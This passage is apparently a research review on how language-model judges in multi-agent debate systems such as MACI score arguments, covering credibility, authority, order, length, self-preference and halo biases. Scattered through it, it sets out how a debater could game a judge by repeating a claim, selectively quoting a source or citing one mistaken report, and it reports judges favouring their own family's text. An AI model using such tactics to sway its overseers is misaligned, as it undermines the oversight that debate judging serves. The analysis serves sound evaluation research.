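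The comparison with MBFC, which covers 916 of the outlets, has a similar weakness. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about three quarters of those with medium credibility as unreliable. Debaters seldom cite a notorious hoax site, so a judge's rating would matter most for the outlets in the middle.

To study how the models reach their ratings, Loru and colleagues replaced the homepage with the bare web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Reading the page added almost nothing to what GPT-4o mini already associated with the address.

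The models also listed the words that had decided each rating. For unreliable outlets, these were often political terms such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable outlets, they included "local news" and signs of transparency. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on word associations and prior knowledge instead of weighing evidence.

The web-address result supports that conclusion better than the word lists do, because the words a model names afterwards may not be what determined its rating. The models also had little choice but to rely on reputation, since a homepage shows an outlet's headlines and tone but not whether the headlines are true. A human expert who saw only the homepage would have to do the same.

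### One professional standard

A model can reproduce NewsGuard's or MBFC's professional ratings of outlets without being able to judge whether a particular report is true. NewsGuard's criteria include whether an outlet has a corrections policy and discloses its owner, but an outlet that does badly on both can still report a date correctly. MBFC's credibility rating also depends partly on an outlet's traffic and longevity, according to *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study. A model that simply rated big, old outlets as credible would therefore agree with part of MBFC's rating.

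Models may also have read the ratings during training. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three open models rate 27 American and 20 German outlets. GPT-oss-120b named MBFC or AllSides, a site that rates political bias, in only 1.8% of its explanations, but a model can learn from a list without naming it.

The three models agreed with MBFC more than with the public. On American outlets, their ratings were closest to the views of the centre-left, while the German results were more mixed. Yang and Menczer found a liberal bias in all nine models they tested. In Loru and colleagues' study, the models rejected right-leaning outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that right-leaning journalism shares vocabulary with extremist and conspiratorial sites in the training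 data.

These comparisons measure only how far the models' ratings differ from the professional raters', so they can't show which of the two is biased. But these judges would probably penalize a debater for citing a right-leaning newspaper with a good NewsGuard rating. Assigning a partisan role makes the problem worse. When Yang and Menczer told models to identify as a Democrat or a Republican, the models rated outlets on that side more favourably. A system that gives its debaters partisan roles, as MACI did in its news test, shouldn't also ask them to rate the sources.

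### When two sources conflict

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented facts and sources to isolate the effect of a source's type. A model read two tables about the same fictional person, organisation or building. The tables differed in one detail, such as the location of the headquarters, and the model chose between the two answers. It then read the same tables with a source named above each, such as a newspaper and a social media user. If the probability of an answer rose from 50% to 60%, the source behind it had a net advantage of 10 points. The experiment used 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders.

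Eleven of the 13 open models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers, while an academic title made only a slight difference. The effect of a source's type depended on what it was compared with. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, a table from a government agency had an advantage of 29.6 points over one with no source, but only 3.4 points over one from a social media user.

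Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media version extra support against a government agency.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift towards it | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A second user, in a separate table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| The same user's table, repeated | 30.0 points | Social media |
| A second user, named above the same table | 6.2 points | Government |

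The models did badly at judging whether sources were independent, which is the check that should matter here. A second witness should count for much more than the same witness heard twice, but the difference was only about 4 points. When two witnesses supported the same table, the second hardly counted. The models responded mainly to how often they read the information, and little to how many sources it came from.

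In the bridge debate, B's tourist website would work like the second table, even if the site had copied its date from the local history. If the judge reads the whole transcript, B could get a similar effect by restating 1852 in every round.

Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of the sources. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table and added a prompt about credibility, which together reduced the effect by almost 80%. These results come from models with at most 72 billion parameters that picked an answer without writing out any reasoning. A stronger judge that reasons first might detect that two tables are identical.

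### The name at the top of the page

When a source is a real outlet, what a model learned about that outlet in training affects its credibility judgment. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of neutral news articles and changed only the outlet's name at the top. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open Alibaba model that reads images, whether this was a credible news source. The model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" was 99.8% when the outlet was *The New York Times* and 1% when it was the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

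The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated with MBFC's at 0.88, although with so few outlets the true correlation could be as low as 0.26. It also made mistakes, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, when MBFC ranks them the other way around.

Another experiment also varied the articles' sourcing. One version attributed its facts to named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's brand influenced the answer about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. On average, a badly sourced article from a respected outlet got the equivalent of an 83% chance of "yes", compared with 27% for a well-sourced article from a tabloid.

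The ratio of 1.8 needs careful interpretation because the question was about the news source, so a model that relied on the outlet's name was arguably answering that question. The ratio also depends on the contrasts the researchers chose. The *Times* and the *Enquirer* are about as far apart as two outlets can be, whereas both versions of an article contained the same facts. Across seven models, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44.

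The wording of the question strongly affected the model's answers. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the answers depended on the article rather than the outlet's brand. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and disregard the outlet removed 89% of the brand's advantage. The model could recognise good sourcing, but when asked about credibility it mostly responded to the outlet's reputation. A separate rating for source credibility, like the one in the original 2023 version of CRIT, is likely to produce the same response.

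A source's name can also outweigh merit when a model has to choose between items. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents that search for a user, for instance for a hotel to book or a paper to cite. When one item came from a source the model favoured and its rival came from one it disfavoured, the model chose the first item about two thirds of the time even though it met one requirement fewer. When the sources were swapped, the model almost never chose that item. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and so did filling in missing information about the items. This suggests that the models partly used the name to guess at missing information, so a judge that is given the relevant passage may have less need to rely on the name.

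Some of these preferences are reasonable, because a source's credibility depends partly on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models favour ACL, a computational linguistics conference, for papers in that field and CVPR, a computer vision conference, for papers about vision. But the study controlled for content, so the models were responding to the conference's name rather than the paper's quality.

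### From the outlet to the claim

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the credibility of content from the credibility of the source that spreads it. A debate judge needs to know whether the content is credible, but an outlet's rating only describes the source.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a respected outlet gets 98% of its factual statements right and a poor one gets 85% right. A statement from the poor outlet is still very likely to be true, so the outlet's low rating alone is a weak reason to reject it.

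Reputation is more informative when the two outlets contradict each other and exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, the respected outlet is right in

0.98 × 0.15 / (0.98 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 0.85) = 90%

of such conflicts. This is a good argument for letting reputation count for something.

The trouble is that debaters choose what to cite. A debater with a false claim needs only one respectable report that made the same mistake. If 50 respected outlets covered the matter independently, and each had a 2% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one did is

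1 − 0.98^50 = 64%.

The debater can search for that report and cite it, and the judge will see that it comes from an outlet that is right 98% of the time. But that rate covers all the outlet's statements, and the debater picked this statement because it supports a particular side.

### References the judge can't open

A citation can also fail because the source doesn't exist or doesn't contain the claim. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined how four open models treat references they can't access. The models compared pairs of answers to scientific questions. Human researchers, who could access the sources, had already chosen the better answer in each pair.

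On the larger set of 12,249 pairs, people slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, and the models' preference for variety was about three to four times as strong. Variety is a reasonable sign of thorough research if the sources are real and relevant. A judge that can't open them has to assume they are, so a debater could benefit from spreading its citations over more titles.

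In the smaller set of 169 pairs, some answers had citations that didn't match their reference lists, such as a number in the text with no entry in the list. People clearly penalised this, and were 10 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of extra mismatches. The models showed no significant penalty, though a small one could have gone undetected with so few pairs. These mismatches are visible on the page, and a few lines of code could find them.

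Hou and colleagues then corrupted the reference lists by giving the references future years, giving them wrong past years, or shuffling the words in their titles. Each change made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose the answer. But when they mixed up the web addresses so that the titles no longer matched their links, the drop was only 2 to 4 points and was statistically significant for just two of the four judges. A person who followed the links would notice the mismatch immediately.

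Every judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, even though a future publication date is impossible and a wrong past one looks normal. The judges therefore weren't mainly looking for impossible dates. They may have recognised some papers and their correct dates, or they may have marked down references that looked old.

None of these changes resembles a convincing fake reference, which would have a plausible title, author and year and no visible errors. A judge might suspect such a reference because the title is unfamiliar, but the title of any real paper published after the judge's training ended would be unfamiliar too.

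Judging whether a source supports a claim is easier than judging whether the source is credible, because a judge with the right passage can at least attempt it by reading. But in Chang and Chang's chikungunya example, the judge gave 0.90 for evidence after seeing only the name of the CDC guidelines. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about what judges see. One part lists only the argument and minimal context, and another adds the passages the debater cites.

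Showing the judge those passages helps, but the debater selects them. Suppose the guidelines list pain in the small joints as typical of chikungunya, and say two sentences later that doctors need a blood test to tell it from dengue. A debater could quote the first statement accurately and leave out the one about the blood test. MACI's text-similarity filter wouldn't catch this, because it compares the passages with the task, not with the debater's claim. Even a passage that contradicts the claim would tend to pass, because it is usually on the same subject.

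Even with the full text, a judge must do more than match words to tell whether a source supports a claim. A judge that looked only for matching details would accept A's register entry, which mentions a bridge, the right place and the year 1820 but doesn't show that the bridge survived.

Chang and Chang tested their judge by replacing it with another model and by reversing the order of the arguments. To find out how much of the 0.90 came from the CDC's name, they could have replaced the name with that of an invented agency, or kept the name and supplied an irrelevant passage.

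### Invented authority

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines authority bias as a tendency to prefer answers with citations or authoritative references, whether or not the answers are correct. It samples 500 pairs of answers to test each of several biases.

A common way to test for authority bias is to attach invented references to a wrong answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a Llama model adds one or two fake citations and some academic jargon to the wrong answer without changing its claim. It also degrades the right answer, for instance by making it casual or hesitant. This is a demanding test, but it is hard to tell whether a judge that picks the wrong answer is responding to the citations, the jargon or the hesitancy of the other answer.

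Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) used a cleaner design in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. Their 220,564 prompts combine true and false claims with real and invented citations, and they compared the results with those from prompts without citations. The seven models they tested responded to the claims directly and didn't judge a debate. Both real and invented citations made the models hallucinate more often.

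The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. A model that simply deferred to the citation would have accepted the claim and been right, so deference doesn't explain the increase. The models may have become suspicious of the claim, or accepted the invented paper and made up more details about it. Either reaction would be a problem in a judge. A debater who is right but cites a paper that doesn't exist should lose credit for the citation, but the judge shouldn't conclude that the claim is false.

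Legal claims were less affected than others. The journal's prestige made hardly any difference, so an invented reference apparently doesn't need a famous journal's name to have an effect. Some signs of authority have much less effect. In Liao and Cao's screenshots, neither a named author nor an authority quoted in the article influenced the rating much.

Labels can also sway a judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most preferred answers labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and lastly those of unknown origin. They also preferred answers labelled 2025 to those labelled 1950, which fits the idea that Hou and colleagues' judges were biased against old-looking references. The judges seldom mentioned the dates in their written explanations, and in one test GPT-4o never mentioned the authorship label. Reading a judge's explanations can reveal a source's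 influence when the judge gives the source's authority as its reason, as MACI's judge did, but it would miss most of the influence in the label experiments.

### Opening the source

A judge with a search tool can solve several of these problems. It can look up the title, follow the link, find the passage and read the text around it. In the invented example, it would find that the medical guidelines go on to require a blood test. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges this kind of access. Search may also help a judge tell whether two sources are independent. If the tourist website credits the local history for its date, the judge can count the two as one source. If the website gives no credit, identical wording would still suggest a shared origin.

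A judge can't open every source, however. In another experiment, Loru and colleagues had agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash visit the websites of 37 Italian-language news outlets, but some sites blocked the agents, leaving 27 to evaluate. A judge that treats a blocked page as a missing source would penalise genuine references.

Access to the pages also didn't make the agents good at judging credibility. They read each outlet's homepage and up to two articles, rated the outlet on five criteria and decided whether it was reliable. They caught all the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable but struggled to recognise the reliable ones. The 50 people who followed the same steps did worse, and their ratings showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. These results are rough because they cover only 27 outlets.

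The task was difficult partly because the agents never left the outlet's own site. Professional fact-checkers often read laterally, checking what other sources report about a site or claim, because an article seldom contains the evidence that it is wrong.

The same is true of B's local history. A judge that opened it would find the year 1852, as B reported, so B's evidence score would probably go up. Nothing in the book would prompt the judge to look for the separate record that could expose the misprint.

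## How consistent are the scores, and what moves them besides the argument?

A judge should give B's argument the same score each time, even if it can't find the misprint in B's local history. The score also shouldn't change because B speaks second instead of first, or because someone adds a sentence that contributes nothing. Researchers can test for these changes without knowing which bridge is older.

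### Measuring a bias

The basic method is to change one feature that shouldn't matter, keep the argument the same, and count how often the verdict changes. That count is too high on its own, because a judge may change its verdict when it reads exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract the changes that occur on repetition:

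bias = share of verdicts that change with the feature − share that change on plain repetition.

If swapping two arguments changes 15 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 9, the order accounts for about 6.

The result also depends on which answer the researchers add the feature to. If they add padding only to the worse answer, a judge that penalizes padding will look unbiased, or even unusually accurate. The same judge will be less accurate when the better answer is padded.

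The way a program reads the verdict can make a judge look more biased than it is. Some programs save time by looking only at the probabilities of the judge's first token, but judges don't always start with the verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 comparisons in which the judge started with something else. Swapping the order of the answers changed 90% of the verdicts read from the first token, but only 48% of the verdicts the judges went on to write.

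### Repeated runs

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so their scores vary somewhat between runs. Stureborg and colleagues described inconsistent model judges in 2024. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Each judge's agreement across its own runs (alpha) was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

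Newer judges seem more consistent. The five 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on user questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent. For numerical scores, *GAUGE* (2026) had a judge rate 48 transcripts three times and found a reliability of 0.87, where 1 means that repetition made no difference.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 doesn't make a judge completely consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge changed about 2.9% of its verdicts with every setting fixed. A likely cause is that servers process requests in varying groups, which slightly changes the rounding and can change a close verdict.

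### Order

In 2023, the paper by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench described how language model judges tend to prefer answers in a particular position. Lukassen and colleagues found that, by the measure above, answer order changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for their two 2024 judges, but at most 6% for any of their 2026 judges. They conclude that this bias has almost disappeared from current models.

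A judge's verdict on a debate may depend on the order in which it reads the arguments. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models choose the better of two summaries of nearly equal length, using 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Swapping the order of the summaries changed 24% of the verdicts for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. These rates include verdicts that would have changed on a rerun without the swap, and the judges were older or cheaper models, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. But the summaries were also very similar in content, as arguments between two strong debaters may be.

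Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can find little else to separate two texts. They also found that the favoured position depends on the prompt's layout. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article below them, the figures were 7% and 26%. Judges favoured the position next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

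Some recent judges still strongly prefer one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent comparisons in the same test.

A judge can also be sensitive to order without favouring either position much. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on 100 English comparisons. The model's verdict changed with the order of the answers in 37 of them, but coming first raised an answer's chance of winning by only 7 points, because most of the changes cancelled out in the average. A debater can still lose a particular comparison because of the order.

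Chance can explain only so many reversals. If the order had no effect and a judge chose argument X with probability p each time, its two verdicts would differ with probability

2 × p × (1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals in 55% of pairs across four older families of open models, so the order must have mattered.

In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges were right on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference to the verdict, so a stable verdict can easily be wrong. On pairs where the verdict changed with the order, they were right 47% to 51% of the time, as expected when one of the two verdicts has to be wrong.

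### Length

Saito and colleagues gave an early account of model judges' preference for long answers in 2023. The preference probably arises because longer answers often contain more information, and because the people whose ratings help train the models also like them. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken-dialogue systems, measured this preference at 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in people.

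In Zarei and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, the longer one won 74% of the time, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After they equalised the lengths, leaving a typical difference of one word, the longer one won 57%. Cutting a summary removes facts as well as words, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original preference was for length and how much was for the extra facts.

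Padding separates the effect of length from that of content, because it adds words but no content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padded answers and also compared complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. Three judges preferred the padded answers, but they also chose the complete answer over the shortened one in at least 88% of cases. They evidently distinguished useful extra text from padding, but still gave padding some credit.

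Current models may penalize padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. All five judges in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study turned against the better answer too often when it was padded. A debater who writes at length because earlier judges favored length could now lose points.

Persuasion techniques can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early framing of the case (anchoring). Together, these techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points. Length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but none of the four effects was statistically significant alone. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at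 least one model.

### The judge's own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise their own writing and favour it. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good.

Awuni and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the answers fixed and comparing judges. Models from four families judged one another's answers, but never their own. The table gives the share of comparisons that two of the families won.

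| Answers written by | Same-family judge | Other judges, average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. A simpler method, which compares how each judge treats its own family and the others, gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. The difference is mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The average over all four families was 6.7 points.

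The judges probably favored text from their own model family because it was more predictable to them. They gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text, and accounting for this difference reduced the preference by 61%. This makes it more plausible that GPT-5-mini, the judge in the debates about student essays, gave higher grades to arguments that were more predictable to it.

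Current models still show self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in all eight judges it tested on medical answers. On the paper's main measure, the effect was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. However, the apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but this is weak evidence of bias because the other judges also ranked Opus 5 first. It inflated its own scores by only 0.02.

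A judge can also favour itself by marking down a rival. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of three judges to rank GPT-5.6 Sol first. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two gave 8.15 and 8.29. In a debate with weighted answers, marking down an opponent helps a judge as much as inflating its own score.

Other studies find little or no such bias. Three judges in *M-GATE* (2026), which tests translation, raised the scores of their own model's work by an average of only 0.035. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges once it controlled for quality. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found neither length bias nor family bias when judges graded exam answers with a detailed rubric.

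The studies may disagree partly because they used different tasks. A judge that grades against an official exam answer has little room to reward a familiar style. Debate judges usually have no such answer, so the studies that found a larger bias are probably more relevant to debate.

### Wording and scale

The number of options on a rating scale affects how reliably people answer (Preston and Colman, 2000), and language models are sensitive to the scale too. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing the scale's design moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length on average and put about one text in five into a different category. An argument that just passes MACI's filter on one scale might fail on another.

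*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested whether judges follow the descriptions in a rubric or the numbers attached to them. It reversed the numbering, so that the best answer had the lowest number, and then converted the scores back to the original scale. If a judge followed the descriptions, its converted scores would agree with its earlier scores as closely as if the original test had simply been repeated. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was never better after reversal than after simple repetition, and every judge was affected to some degree. Presumably the models have learned from ordinary text that higher numbers mean better quality.

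Finer scales can make judges look less consistent than they are. In *PersistBench* (2026), three judges agreed exactly on the score for 40% of samples on a 5-point scale and 13% on a 10-point scale. The test used only 30 samples, and some of the drop is inevitable because a finer scale gives judges more ways to differ by one point.

Prompt wording can change how strict a judge is without changing its accuracy much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models decide whether answers were correct. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by up to 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, but accuracy seldom changed much. Accuracy can stay about the same because a stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones.

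Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments by Hu and colleagues in which model judges often relied on their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. Researchers also use definitions inconsistently. One benchmark defines fluency as well-written, grammatical sentences. Of three later studies that used the benchmark to test model judges, one changed the definition, one left it out, and one kept it but added "disfluency", a term for a speech problem.

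Even a judge that follows the rubric must pick one reading of any vague criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this choice can then look as if it came from the rubric. In the chikungunya example, MACI's judge apparently took "evidence support" to mean the authority of the source.

### When one criterion colours another

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences ratings of separate qualities. This effect could be why validity and credibility got the same rating in every row of CRIT's advertising example. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that model judges tend to give similar scores on different criteria even when an answer is clearly weaker on some of them.

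Good writers tend to be good at several things, so similar scores across criteria don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation that remained between criteria after accounting for an essay's overall quality. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.07 to 0.36 for the model judges and 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On a second set, it was 0.27 to 0.58 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. So the models showed no more of a halo effect than the more affected human rater, and usually less.

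The paper's preregistered comparison gave the opposite result, because it compared models and people on different essays and scales. The human halo figures also changed a lot with the statistical method, from 0.00–0.26 when the human raters were analysed alone to 0.36–0.59 when the models were included. Comparing halo figures from different studies therefore makes little sense.

A more direct test of a debate judge would be to delete a citation and leave the reasoning unchanged. The evidence score should fall and the logic score should stay the same. If both fall, a debater that is only missing a source could receive feedback that its logic needs work.

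*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the common advice to have the judge assess each criterion separately. That keeps one score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the same text each time, so how well it is written could affect every score.

### When only the judge changes

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) kept the answers fixed and varied the judge, testing eight judges on four datasets. Four were Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Two stronger models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as reference judges. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human or benchmark label.

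| Dataset | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (answers designed to mislead) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical questions) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A bigger Qwen judge was much better on LLMBar, no better on PandaLM, and somewhat worse on Judge's Verdict, which had only 200 examples. The MiniMax releases hardly differed on the three datasets of paired answers. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next brought a clear change, both from the smallest Qwen model to the second smallest. Upgrading the judge therefore doesn't reliably improve a debate system, and a judge's results on one kind of question are weak evidence of how it will do on another.

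Stronger judges were less biased on LLMBar. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen model and 12% to 15% from the MiniMax models. Verbosity bias, measured by adding a fixed piece of harmless padding, fell from 55% to about 13%. Across the eight judges, accuracy and sensitivity to order had a correlation of −0.96. Part of that correlation is automatic, because when a swap reverses a verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Eight models from two families are also a small sample.

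Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges discuss their verdicts. The smallest Qwen model's verdicts improved by up to 32 percentage points when paired with a much stronger judge. But the program counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A, and nobody recorded how often this happened. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from replacing these default votes with real ones.

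### MACI's consistency tests

Chang and Chang ran three consistency tests on MACI's judge.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges score the same arguments | 150 arguments | Alpha of 0.68 |
| A judge from another family replaces the first | 100 debates | 2 or 3 winners change |
| The order of the debaters is reversed | 50 arguments | Scores change by 0.038 on average |

The first test measures how much different judges agree on individual arguments. Alpha was 0.68 (margin of error 0.63 to 0.73), just above 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Chang and Chang therefore call the agreement "tentatively acceptable" and use the scores as weights, not as a final ruling. Three judges could agree this much even if they all overrated arguments that name a respected agency.

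The second test is easier to pass, although its result looks more impressive. A winner depends on the scores of several arguments, so random errors partly cancel, and a clear lead can survive quite large errors. In the debates where the winner changed, the two sides' scores were only about 0.06 apart. Chang and Chang don't report how many of the 100 debates were that close. With only 100 debates, the true rate of changed winners could be as high as 7% or 8%.

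For the second test, Chang and Chang's example of a swap is replacing Gemini with Claude. Under their rule, Gemini judges the debates between GPT-4o and Claude, so Claude would be grading its own arguments. If that happened, the small number of changed winners is mild evidence that self-preference wasn't strong. It would help to know whether the changed results favoured Claude.

The third test can show very little about order bias. MACI's judges don't see the opponent's text, so the order of the debaters has almost no way to affect the scores. The judges also ran at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some randomness, and Chang and Chang don't report how much the scores change when the same prompt is repeated. If repetition also moves scores by 0.038, reversing the order had no measurable effect. The test does show that scores were fairly stable across two runs, with a rank correlation of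 0.92.

None of the three tests changes the length of an argument, its style or the wording of the rubric. Human experts also didn't check the scores, so the tests measure consistency but don't show whether the scores measure what they are meant to.

### Why a steady bias is worse than noise

MACI's running grade combines 80% of the old grade with 20% of the new score. Suppose one judge scores debater A 0.1 too high in every round, while another makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both distort the grade by about the same amount in the first round, but over later rounds the first judge's errors add up while the second's partly cancel out.

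| | Error from the steady bias | Typical error from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| After three rounds | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| After ten rounds | 0.089 | 0.033 |
| In the limit | 0.100 | 0.033 |

The random errors partly cancel across rounds, but the bias recurs in every round and eventually enters the grade in full. MACI also averages over several arguments and three judges, which further reduces the noise but not any bias the judges share.

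The effect on the weights is small in a short debate. If both debaters deserve a score of 0.7 and the judge gives A 0.8, A's weight after three rounds is 0.52 instead of 0.50. But the advantage goes to the same debater each time, so over thousands of debates it can decide many close cases in that debater's favor.

The bias affects the filter much more than the random error does. An argument that deserves 0.35 is just above MACI's initial threshold of 0.30. A judge with the random error would reject it 31% of the time. If the debater repeated it in three rounds, that judge would reject it in all three only 3% of the time. A judge that always scores it 0.1 too low would reject it every time.

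Noise does more harm under SocraSynth's stopping rule, because a constant bias disappears when the program compares one round with the next.

The calculation for the weights also assumes that the bias is constant, but it may grow as the models react to one another. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) studied how models treat an answer differently depending on whether it is their own or another model's. In all five models tested, this bias was stronger in the second round than in the first. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), models chose the better of two answers, read one another's choices and chose again. They quickly converged on the same biased decision, and making their answers more random weakened both the consensus and the bias.

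## Does feedback from a judge make debaters more accurate?

A biased or noisy judge can still be worth having if its feedback corrects more answers than it spoils. Chang writes this balance as an equation in the September 2026 revision of EVINCE, the same revision that withdrew the earlier theorem about optimal pairing. It uses three numbers:

- p, the chance that the first answer is right;
- r, the repair rate, which is the chance that the debate corrects a wrong first answer;
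- f, the corruption rate, which is the chance that it spoils a right one.

A final answer can be right in two ways. Either the first answer was right and survived, or it was wrong and the debate repaired it:

final accuracy = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × r.

Subtracting the initial accuracy, p, leaves

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × f.

Suppose feedback corrects 30% of a debater's wrong answers but makes 10% of its right answers wrong. A debater that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 gains 12 and loses 6, so its accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. A debater that starts with 90 gains 3 and loses 9, so its accuracy falls by 6 points. If r is the share of wrong answers corrected and f is the share of right answers made wrong, feedback leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy is r / (r + f), which is 75% here.

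The same judge can therefore help a weak debater and harm a strong one. The rates will also differ between debaters in practice. A strong debater's remaining errors are probably hard to correct, but the debater may also defend its right answers better.

Final accuracy alone doesn't show how often debate corrects wrong answers or how often it makes right ones wrong. In EVINCE's test on 304 diagnoses, GPT-4 scored 82.8% alone and 87.5% in debates with Claude 3. The debates could have corrected about 27% of the wrong diagnoses without changing any right ones, or corrected about 75% while making 10% of the right ones wrong. These estimates are rough because the scoring gave partial credit for a right diagnosis lower on the list. Chang recorded neither rate, and neither can be worked out from MACI's gain over majority vote.

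### From an objection to a new answer

Feedback changes an answer in three steps. The judge objects, the debater gives way, and the debater picks a new answer. Suppose a judge objects to 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the debater gives way to 60% of objections, and half of its replacements for wrong answers are right. Then

repair rate = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21,

corruption rate = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

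The corruption rate has no third factor because a debater that abandons the only right answer always ends up with a wrong one. After abandoning a wrong answer, a debater that guesses among the other nine options of a ten-option question picks the right one one time in nine.

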